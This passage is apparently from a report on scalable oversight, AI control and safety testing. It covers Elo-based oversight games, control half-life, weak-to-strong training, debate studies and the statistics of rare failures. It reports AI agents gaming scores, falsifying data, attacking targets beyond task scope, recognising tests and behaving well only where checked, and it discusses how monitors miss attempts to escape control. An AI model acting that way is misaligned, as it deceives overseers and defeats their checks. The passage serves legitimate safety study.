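Now take a general gap of 800 and a game gap of 400. At equal general ability, the overseer is then 400 points ahead at the game and wins about 91 per cent of the time. The outcome depends on the number of steps:

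| Steps | Game gap in each step | Success in each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | −200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | −300 | 85% | 27% |

Adding steps to the chain gives each overseer an easier opponent but also creates more opportunities to fail. Success in a single step can never exceed 91 per cent, the rate against an equally able adversary, so after a certain point more steps lower the chain's overall chance of success. Four steps work best here, but the chain still fails two times in three.

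Nesting helps only if overseers already have an advantage. If the general gap and the game gap are both 800, overseers and adversaries of equal ability are evenly matched. One step then succeeds about 1 per cent of the time and two steps about 0.8 per cent. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best in this case. Where overseers have an overwhelming advantage, the best number of steps approaches one for every 174 points of general gap.

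They find that if the game gap stays the same, a larger general gap makes oversight easier. In the example, raising the general gap from 800 to 1,200 lifts the best chance of success from 33 to 83 per cent. But keeping the game gap at 400 while the general gap grows assumes that adversaries of any given ability are worse at the game, so that overseers lead adversaries of equal general ability by 800 points instead of 400. In a real game the slopes are fixed and a wider general gap normally brings a wider game gap, so the finding does not mean that cleverer AI systems are easier to oversee.

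The formula's result also depends heavily on the assumption that steps fail independently. If each of four steps succeeds 76 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds 33 per cent of the time when failures are unrelated. It would succeed 76 per cent of the time if all the failures happened in the same chains, and 4 per cent if no two ever happened in the same chain. The experiments tested only single steps, so they don't show which figure is closest to the truth, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence could make the errors better or worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to combine judgments whose uncertainties are correlated. This gap is serious because successive overseers are likely to come from the same company and learn from much the same data.

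The calculation also assumes that people can trust a system once it has lost its game, and so can promote it to overseer. But finding a hidden fault does not change whatever disposition led the system to put it there. Somebody would have to retrain or replace the system, and then establish that this had worked. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), which applies the capability-gap framework to negotiations between unequal models, describes a related worry from earlier research, that a strong model may behave as its weak supervisor expects wherever the supervisor can check, and misbehave elsewhere. If so, each promotion could pass the problem up the chain even if no overseer had lost a game.

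*Minimal Oversight* (2026) objects that the measured relationship between the capability gap and oversight success is not accompanied by a principled theory of how to allocate oversight. The search for the best number of steps partly answers this objection, but it spaces the steps evenly and does not account for the resources each one takes.

### Success rates at a gap of 400

Engels and colleagues then replaced the invented slopes with the fitted ones and calculated the best number of steps for each of the four games. The abstract of the final version of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (NeurIPS 2025) gives the highest success rates that nesting can reach at a general gap of 400, which are 51.7 per cent for Debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent for Wargames. The rates fall further as the gap grows. According to the team's blog post, they are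 close to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000, although in the final version of the paper Debate levels off near 50 per cent.

In debate, the judge was right 51.7 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The judge therefore learned almost nothing from the debate, even though the result looks like an exception to the others.

Engels and colleagues write that random players almost never win the other three games, but this seems to be wrong for Mafia. If the villagers removed a player at random each day, choosing among themselves and the hidden opponent, they would remove the opponent in 37.5 per cent of games that open with a day and 47 per cent of games that open with a night. The predicted 13.5 per cent is far lower than either. Perhaps a sufficiently able opponent can mislead a group so thoroughly that it would do better not to talk. It's also possible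 that the straight lines don't hold when extended that far.

The lines are open to doubt at a gap of 400, which nobody tested. The models' Arena ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap between any two of them was 274. The experiment measured the slopes only within the tested range, so the four percentages are forecasts rather than empirical bounds in the sense defined earlier.

### The Compton constant and the control half-life

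Engels and colleagues want researchers to use better versions of these games to estimate the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence. They call this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the first atomic bomb. They cite a story, which they call apocryphal, that Compton and colleagues put the chance of the bomb igniting the atmosphere at less than 3 in 100,000, and that Compton therefore supported the Trinity test of July 1945. A Guardian article of May 2025, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, gives a figure about 90 times lower, slightly less than one in three million, from an interview Compton gave in 1959.

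Estimates of the risk of losing control of superintelligence differ much more. Engels and colleagues cite Geoffrey Hinton as expecting loss of control by default, Dario Amodei as putting the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, and Yann LeCun as considering it negligible. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations* reports a figure of 90 per cent from Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the paper with Engels and wants the companies to calculate the risk themselves. Tegmark's figure is close to the failure rates for Backdoor Code and Wargames, but the paper leaves open whether scalable oversight will work in the real world and says that only more realistic games could provide an estimate.

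Even in a perfect game, the failure rate would be the chance of losing control if the AI tries to escape, because the researchers tell the adversary to try to win. The Compton constant also depends on how likely the AI is to try, which no game that assigns the role of adversary can measure. If a system had a 10 per cent chance of trying and would succeed in 90 per cent of attempts, the risk would be 9 per cent.

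The constant describes a single occasion. Companies will probably build and deploy such systems again and again, and if any one failure is permanent, the risks add up. Let p be the chance of failure on each occasion and τ the time between occasions. The chance of still having control after time t is

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

The control half-life is the time at which this reaches one half:

t½ = τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − p)

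If there is one occasion a month on which control could fail, and a 1 per cent chance of failure each time, the half-life of control (the time until the chance of having kept it falls to 50 per cent) is about 69 months, a little under six years. With a 10 per cent chance, it is less than seven months. To have a 99 per cent chance of keeping control for ten years, the monthly risk would need to be below about 1 in 12,000. By comparison, a nuclear reactor at the American limit for core damage has a half-life of almost 7,000 years.

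Under this formula, policy can lengthen the half-life by reducing either the risk on each occasion or how often the occasions arise. If a developer took a 1 per cent risk once a year instead of once a month, the half-life would be 69 years. This would be a gain only if the yearly step were no more dangerous than a monthly one, which is doubtful if the developer makes a year's progress in one jump.

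*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same arithmetic for an AI agent working through a long task, where a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right leaves less than an even chance of getting 69 steps right. It treats this calculation only as a baseline, because agents can recover from mistakes and because what has already happened changes the risk of the next step. The control half-life counts only permanent failures, so recovery does not affect it, but the risk can still depend on what has already happened. If the monthly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2 per cent, the risk in the first month is still 1 per cent, but the chance of still having control after 69 months is 62 per cent, and it never falls as low as one half. Each safe month is some evidence that the risk is zero. If the monthly risk instead starts at 1 per cent and rises by one percentage point a year,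 the half-life drops from 69 months to about 35. Models of the race between oversight and capability are attempts to work out whether the risk is rising or falling.

Where failures are not permanent, a much higher failure rate may be acceptable, and weak overseers can sometimes keep failures to that rate. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines several weaker overseers' objections to a stronger agent's actions, and adjusts how cautious the system is according to how often violations occur. With a target violation rate of 10 per cent, the researchers measured 9.7 per cent in a software engineering environment and 10.9 per cent in a set of text adventure games that record unethical choices. The method has a mathematical guarantee on the rate of violations over a period, which assumes that somebody learns after every step whether a violation occurred. The researchers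 say that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It works by learning from failures, and nobody could adjust the system after a failure that ended human control.

### From games to real oversight

The adversaries in the four games were models prompted to play that role. Engels and colleagues would have preferred models trained over time to work against their overseers, but many of the models were proprietary and outsiders could not retrain them this way. They note that prompting may understate what a truly adversarial model could do. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames so often that they left it out. For these overseers and tasks, the measured failure rates are therefore better evidence of how often oversight can fail than of how reliable it will be.

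The models are also old. The strongest, a version of GPT-4o, is several generations behind the systems that companies sell in December 2026. Newer models might lie on the same lines, or have reached the flat part of the curve in one role and not in the other. This would be fairly easy to check, since the team has published its code. Later work has mostly borrowed the framework or asked related questions. For example, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) studies how oversight scales when a lie detector picks out suspicious answers during the labelling of training data. That is closer to the realistic settings that Engels and colleagues asked for, but it doesn't test the slopes they reported.

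Arena ratings are a doubtful measure of general ability. They record which answers people like, so a model that gives friendly, well-formatted answers can outrank a more able one. Engels and colleagues suspect that this explains some points far from the curve, even in the counting game. An error in the ratings shifts every point sideways and changes the slopes on which all the forecasts depend.

There is also no Arena rating for human engineers, so even perfectly measured curves could not show how large the gap is between an engineer and a given AI system. Every overseer in the four games was a language model, and people may respond differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the difference its title describes. The four games therefore provide the least evidence about the first step of a nested chain that begins with a person.

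## Experiments in which the supervisor knows less than the AI

In the Elo-rated games, one model was trying to beat the other. Oversight can also fail without an opponent, because the overseer doesn't know the right answer. An engineer at the online shop might approve a faulty change that an aligned agent wrote by mistake. If the company trains its next agent on the engineer's verdicts, the error goes into the training data. Researchers study this problem by pairing a strong AI system with a less able or less informed supervisor, on questions whose answers the researchers already know.

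Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people an unreliable AI assistant to chat with while they worked on hard questions. The people did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it. This was encouraging, but neither the people nor the assistant was much more capable than the other. To study a wide gap in ability, researchers mostly replaced the human supervisor with a small AI model.

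### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small language model on a task and had it label new examples, getting some of them wrong. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on the correct answers, which gave a ceiling for what it could do. Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

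(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the small model labels 70 per cent of code changes correctly, and the large model reaches 90 per cent when it learns from correct labels. If the large model reaches 80 per cent when it learns from the small model's labels, it has recovered (80 − 70) / (90 − 70), or half of the gap. It would recover none of the gap if it only copied the small model's answers. Because the measure is relative, a model can recover a large share of the gap and still make many errors. If the large model reached only 75 per cent with correct labels, for example, it could recover the whole gap and still be wrong a quarter of the time.

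Burns and colleagues use the term "weak-to-strong generalization" for a student's tendency to outperform the supervisor that trained it, even though the training rewards it for agreeing with that supervisor. The explanation they favour is that a large model has already learned most of what it needs from ordinary text. For example, it can tell a positive film review from a negative one before anyone trains it to, and the supervisor's labels mainly show it which question to answer.

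How much of the gap students recovered depended heavily on the task. On 22 standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40 per cent when the supervisor was not much smaller, but almost nothing when the supervisor was one of the smallest. Students did worst on reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. They usually recovered about 10 per cent and almost never more than 20. This was also the task closest to real supervision, because companies train chatbots with reward models. Burns and colleagues say they could not explain why results differed between language tasks and reward modelling.

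The researchers improved the language results by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the typical share of the performance gap recovered rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. This works only if the student is usually right when it disagrees. A company that trained its agent to overrule its engineers would need another way to find out when the engineers had been right.

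Burns and colleagues also tried a chain of increasingly large models, each training the next. This helped considerably on chess, a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Engels and colleagues later calculated the odds of success for a similar arrangement, nested oversight.

A student that trains for too long starts to copy its supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between student and supervisor was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data, and the researchers could identify the best stopping point only because they had the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a mathematical account of this. Its bounds show that the student is limited mainly by the training objective and by the supervisor's accuracy and calibration, meaning how well the supervisor's confidence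 matches how often it is right.

In 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, and recovered at best 23 per cent of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 per cent in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data.

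That result is less general than it looks. The student was a small model with four billion parameters. When the team used Anthropic's production systems to apply another of the agents' best methods to Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied the method badly. The agents also raised their scores in ways that did not solve the problem. The researchers had predicted none of these, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. The agents could make progress so quickly only because a scoring system with the correct answers graded every attempt.

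### Debates before a judge who has not read the story

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave the supervisor less information than the AI. A judge chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story without reading the story. Two AI models that had read it each argued for one of the answers over three rounds. In a separate condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. A program marked every quotation that matched the story exactly, and judges were told to trust only those.

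The judges chose the correct answer this often:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

By the formula for the recovered gap, debate recovered about 63 per cent of the performance AI judges lost by not reading the story, and consultancy recovered about 13 per cent. Human judges did better than AI judges under every arrangement.

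Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, mostly by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that a simulated judge liked best. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, because the selection helped the side with the correct answer more than its opponent. Judges became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. Training an AI to win approval with nobody arguing against it, as a company might, is closer to consultancy than to debate.

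*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was equally likely to argue for either answer. But debate clearly improved on the judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, and results on other tasks were mixed. This may be because one accurate quotation can settle a question about a story the judge hasn't read, while seeing a line of a proof is little help to a judge who can't follow it.

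Later studies suggest that debate helps only under some conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that a weak judge benefits only if the critic is better informed. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined conversations between a person and a single AI, with no critic. When people were unsure of the answer, the AI was equally persuasive whether it argued for the truth or for a falsehood. Falsehoods were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. But 45 per cent of the answers people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. In one experiment, being right also helped AI persuaders less than it helped human ones. These results are consistent with what Khan and colleagues found with consultants. They suggest that an overseer cannot count on false arguments sounding weaker unless someone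 is there to challenge them.

### Judging research proposals

Every question in these experiments had a known answer. Companies increasingly want AI to help decide which research is worth doing, a question that has no known answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research the way experienced researchers do.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Some of the disagreement came from misreading, but more came from different expectations about what would work, or different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which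 a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other experts would agree with the choice of better proposal in these pairs 77 per cent of the time.

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60 per cent of the time, and the worst about 41 per cent. A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent. If all 19 had guessed independently, there would have been a roughly even chance that at least one scored 60 per cent or more. Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence that its score was not just luck. No other model improved with longer reasoning in both of the formats that Baig and colleagues tried, and all the others scored within the range expected from guessing.

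Part of the models' difficulty came from how the proposals were presented. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on the 18 affected pairs rose by 17 points. Better prompting might therefore close some of the gap.

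The experts' labels are also a weak standard. Anthropic says in its summary of the work that human judgement has to serve as the ground truth for tasks this hard to verify, and that it is unclear what the truth should be when people disagree. A model with better judgement than the experts would be marked wrong when it correctly disagreed with them. A commenter on the LessWrong post announcing *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and Fable 5 could not search the web, so neither could form a considered opinion.

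### Repairing failures that a benchmark can count

In the same month, AI agents did very well at a different part of safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that existing benchmarks can measure, such as deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to two days. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

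The agents reduced all ten failures. Each method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, averaged across a failure's benchmarks so that the score was zero if even one of them did not improve. The best methods closed 96 per cent of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants), 82 per cent for deception, 39 per cent for concealing uncertainty and only 26 per cent for sycophancy. The improvements also appeared on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

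Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because they could test around 150 methods per failure and keep the best, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues therefore present the result as an argument for dividing the labour, with people choosing what to measure. They found cheating in 2.4 per cent of the agents' 1,601 attempts and excluded those attempts, but warn that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

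In another test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, designed training data to align a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, its best version had closed 65 per cent of the safety gap on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The two models were nearly equal in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general capabilities index, so the result provides little evidence about larger differences in ability. But it suggests that a slightly weaker supervisor can do useful work when it has an audit to measure its progress.

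### Checkable answers and matters of judgement

These studies suggest that supervision is most reliable where a machine can check an answer or count failures, and least reliable where someone has to judge quality. A plausible reason is that a supervisor with a way to check an answer doesn't need to understand how the AI found it, just as a reader can rely on a computer-checked proof after understanding only the theorem. Without a check, the supervisor can catch only the errors it knows enough to recognize.

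The sharpest comparison comes from two benchmarks that both claim to measure research taste. Models beat experts on the one scored by results, but barely beat guessing on the one scored by opinions. In the first, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), AI models designed experiments on a fixed research problem, and a separate AI agent carried them out. The score depended on how much computing a model needed to match the best human expert. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the expert, although the estimate is rough because there were only eight tasks. The other benchmark tests deciding which problem deserves attention, which is a different skill from choosing the next experiment on a set problem, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having a measurable outcome.

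Other results fit the pattern less well. Students learned almost nothing from very weak supervisors on chess, even though a program can check a chess move, and some of the language tasks on which they did well concerned ethics and common sense. Success seems to depend on whether the supervisor has a check it can use, and in the chess experiment it had only the small model's guesses. Where the supervisor had no check, the result depended on the student's prior knowledge. The 97 per cent that Wen and colleagues reported also came from data on people's preferences, which are highly subjective. But those preferences had already been collected, and the hidden labels let the agents measure success by counting rather than by judgement.

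Low scores on judgement tasks may also partly reflect poor measurement. If experts agree with the labels only 77 per cent of the time, even an excellent judge is unlikely to score much higher. A test with 92 pairs would also miss modest progress. The safer conclusion from TASTE is therefore that nobody has shown AI can judge safety research, rather than that AI can't do it.

A measurable score is not enough either. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes three projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact in which AI agents did alignment research. The scores the agents pursued often failed to capture the purpose of the task. For example, a model could get excellent scores on sycophancy benchmarks and still flatter users in ways no benchmark covers. Researchers who read the agents' long, technical logs also often formed wrong impressions.

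This matters for plans to automate safety research. The goal of such research, according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, is an overall estimate of how safe the next generation of agents is. Agents might correctly fix ten countable failures and still contribute to a badly mistaken estimate, even if none was trying to sabotage the research. Errors in tasks that are hard to supervise tend to go unnoticed, and the paper's summary post points out that human researchers have shared biases too.

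### What the stand-ins leave out

Burns and colleagues identify two reasons their results may be too optimistic. First, their large models had not learned to predict the mistakes of small models, and the largest students copied those mistakes less than smaller students did. A superhuman AI trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting human mistakes. When people train it on their verdicts, it may learn to give the answer they would give instead of the one it has reason to think correct. Second, the large models had read a lot of human text about the kinds of questions in the tests. Knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to draw out with poor labels.

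The debates have a different weakness. Khan and colleagues' judges would have understood the story if they had been allowed to read it, and human judges who did read it were right at least 89 per cent of the time. If a question is beyond human understanding, giving a human judge the missing text would not make them that accurate.

None of the supervised models had been trained to exploit its supervisor's ignorance. Debaters argued for false answers because researchers assigned them those answers, and the students in weak-to-strong training learned from the labels their weaker supervisors gave them. The experiments also end with an answer or a trained model, so they test oversight rather than control.

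All of these studies need an answer key or a panel of experts to score the supervisor, so they can only cover questions that people can already settle. Burns and colleagues suggest making the stand-in more realistic by having children of about eight supervise the strongest models. Researchers could still mark the results, and the supervisors' errors would at least be human ones, of a kind that appears often in the models' training data.

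## How much safety a test can establish

Even with a perfect answer key, people can check only a limited number of answers before a company puts an AI system to use. A popular system may then handle more tasks in an hour than it did in all its tests. The best result a test can give is a record with no failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the model, contains several such results. In one, the evaluator Apollo Research ran the model 20,000 times on a simulated research task that included a warning about the harm false data would do, and the model never falsified the data. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs and on some assumptions that often fail for AI.

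### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with the same probability p on every task, and that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance of n tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would turn up only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

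p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes a number of trials without failing, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about three divided by that number. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.03 per cent. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million such trials. Even that may not be enough, because a system that carries out 100 million tasks a day and fails on one in a million fails about 100 times a day.

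Apollo's 20,000 clean runs give a limit of 0.015 per cent, or about one in 6,700. In a larger test, OpenAI had Astra redo part of each of 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work, and an automated monitor looked for misconduct. It flagged no case of the most serious kind, in which an action is part of a broader misaligned plan. That gives a limit of about one in 18,000. At 100 million tasks a day, a rate just under the limit would mean about 5,500 such cases a day. The true rate is probably far lower, but a test of this size can't establish that.

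The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. If a monitor catches only a share d of them, the limit rises to 3/(nd), so missing half the failures doubles the limit.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem long before AI companies did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure. Even a limit ten times looser, one failure in a billion hours, means one failure in about 114,000 years. By the rule of three, testers would need a failure-free record three times that long to show that a system meets this limit.

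Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the 1.14 million years to 114, but Butler and Finelli noted that testers of such expensive equipment could rarely afford more than ten. AI companies can run thousands of copies, but grading is harder to speed up because somebody has to determine whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

Extrapolating from past bug fixes doesn't help much either. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to meet the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to show up.

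Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after a clean test. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the software runs for T hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

T / (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting a million more. An observer who gives it even odds of lasting a million hours after such a short test must have more or less believed beforehand that it would, and in that case the test contributes almost nothing.

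A developer's track record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company whose first ten models all proved safe would still have about an 8 per cent chance of failing with the eleventh. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, but lists as a limitation that capabilities and dispositions might change suddenly with scale. The formula assumes that the next model resembles the previous ones, so after such a change the chance of failure could be higher than 8 per cent.

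### Numerical targets in aviation and nuclear power

The best-known target in aviation allows a civil airliner fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini show that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure. This is a reasonable requirement for one critical system among many.

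The same reasoning gives a much stricter target for a widely used AI system. At 100 million tasks a day, keeping the chance of any catastrophe in a year to 10 per cent would require a rate of no more than one catastrophe per 350 billion tasks. Showing this by testing alone would take about a trillion tasks without a catastrophe, or 28 years of use at that daily rate.

The aviation target excludes software faults. For software, regulators have relied largely on how the developers worked. The avionics standard DO-178B, for example, required developers to reach a demanding level of test coverage (the share of a program's logic that the tests exercise), although studies had not established that this was worth its high cost. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because no available method gave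 trustworthy results. Another standard, IEC 61508, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but states that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Johnson and Butler report in *Design for Validation* that the British regulator certified the Airbus A320 while admitting that nobody could fully verify its software.

Engineers also gain confidence by making small changes to trusted designs, keeping designs simple, and building things to withstand more stress than they will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini thought these methods usually help less with software. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 20, but a program that handles one input correctly may fail on a very similar one. The methods help AI developers even less, because a new generation of models can differ greatly from the last and nobody designs a neural network part by part.

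The American limit on the risk of core damage in a nuclear reactor is one in 10,000 per year. That is far too low to test on whole reactors, so engineers have to calculate the risk from the reliability of the parts. They rate an emergency shutdown system by how often it fails when needed. If a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once in ten years, and the system fails one time in 1,000, a needed shutdown will fail once in 10,000 years on average. About 3,000 trials without a failure would be enough to support the shutdown system's part of the calculation.

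An AI developer can likewise estimate how often harmful attempts will go undetected by multiplying how often an agent makes them by how often a monitor misses them. The miss rates of several monitors can be multiplied together only if their misses are unrelated. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which different teams wrote versions of the same program so that the versions could back one another up. This improved reliability much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. Two AI monitors that each miss one attempt in 1,000 would together miss one in a million if their misses were unrelated. If half the attempts that get past one monitor also get past the other, the two together miss one in 2,000.

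### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Testers lose information if they record only whether each answer was acceptable. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that has produced only harmless answers may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They estimated it by repeating the prompt many times or, for one specific answer, by calculating it from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of that answer.

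Much of the risk comes from the few worst prompts. Jones and colleagues found that as the number of prompts grows, the worst one gets worse in a fairly regular way. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. For large n, −log Q(n) shrinks as a power of n, so log(−log Q(n)) plotted against log n is roughly a straight line. The researchers fit this line to the ten worst prompts in a test and extend it to larger n.

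In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer once in 100 million attempts, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 attempts. With ten times as many prompts, the number of zeros in the attempts needed has halved, from eight to four. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 prompts will produce a harmful answer once in 100 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 once in ten. A tester with 1,000 prompts might therefore see no harmful answers and still could predict that they would be common for the worst of 100,000.

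The main experiments used requests to Claude models for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result from 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all settings this fell to 72 per cent, and the average error was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. Forecasts of how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions were more accurate. But those tests used multiple-choice questions, and the researchers caution that the answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

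By the rule of three, 900 trials without a failure give an upper limit of one in 300 on the failure rate, which would allow 300 failures among 90,000 prompts. The forecasts are more precise because they add an assumption about how the curve continues beyond the data. Nobody has checked that assumption at the scale of real use, since the largest deployment in the experiments was at most 1,000 times the size of the test. The method also assumes that test prompts and real ones come from the same population, which is often false because people looking for a weakness adapt their prompts to the model and customers find new uses for it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers a way to estimate very small elicitation probabilities, which could improve the inputs to such forecasts but would not remove these assumptions.

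### Repetitive trials and unrealistic tests

Many trials in AI safety tests are near copies of one another. Anthropic said it withheld the full results of one test suite for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had shown many clear signs of recognising the test and the suite consisted of many similar variants of three scenarios (quoted in Willison, 2025). If a model behaves the same way in every variant of a scenario, thousands of runs without a failure provide only as much evidence as three, which is enough to rule out failure rates above 63 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

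Weaker correlations also matter. Suppose 10,000 runs consist of 100 scenarios with 100 variants each, and outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1. The usual statistical correction divides the number of runs by 1 + 99 × 0.1, which leaves about 920 and raises the limit from 0.03 to about 0.33 per cent. Correlated failures also tend to arrive together in use, so an average of 100 a day could mean none for weeks and then thousands on the day a new kind of task becomes popular.

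Small differences between a test and real use can matter more than the number of trials. Apollo's 20,000 clean runs all included the warning about harm. In 10,000 runs without it, Astra falsified data 17 times, a rate more than ten times the limit from the clean runs. The two results are consistent because each applies only to the conditions tested. The UK's AI Security Institute found a larger effect when it gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation that could not reach real systems. OpenAI reports that Astra exceeded the scope of the task and attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access.

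OpenAI tried to make a test resemble real work by reusing its employees' tasks. Another model compared each simulated continuation with the original and mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. But OpenAI cautions that outside customers use the model differently from its staff.

### Ability that a test does not draw out

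A model that fails a task may still be able to do it. It may have had too little time, poor tools or unclear instructions, a problem known as under-elicitation, or it may have refused. A success, by contrast, shows that the model can do the task. According to *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, OpenAI counted refusals as successes, because treating them as failures could make the model look less able than it was.

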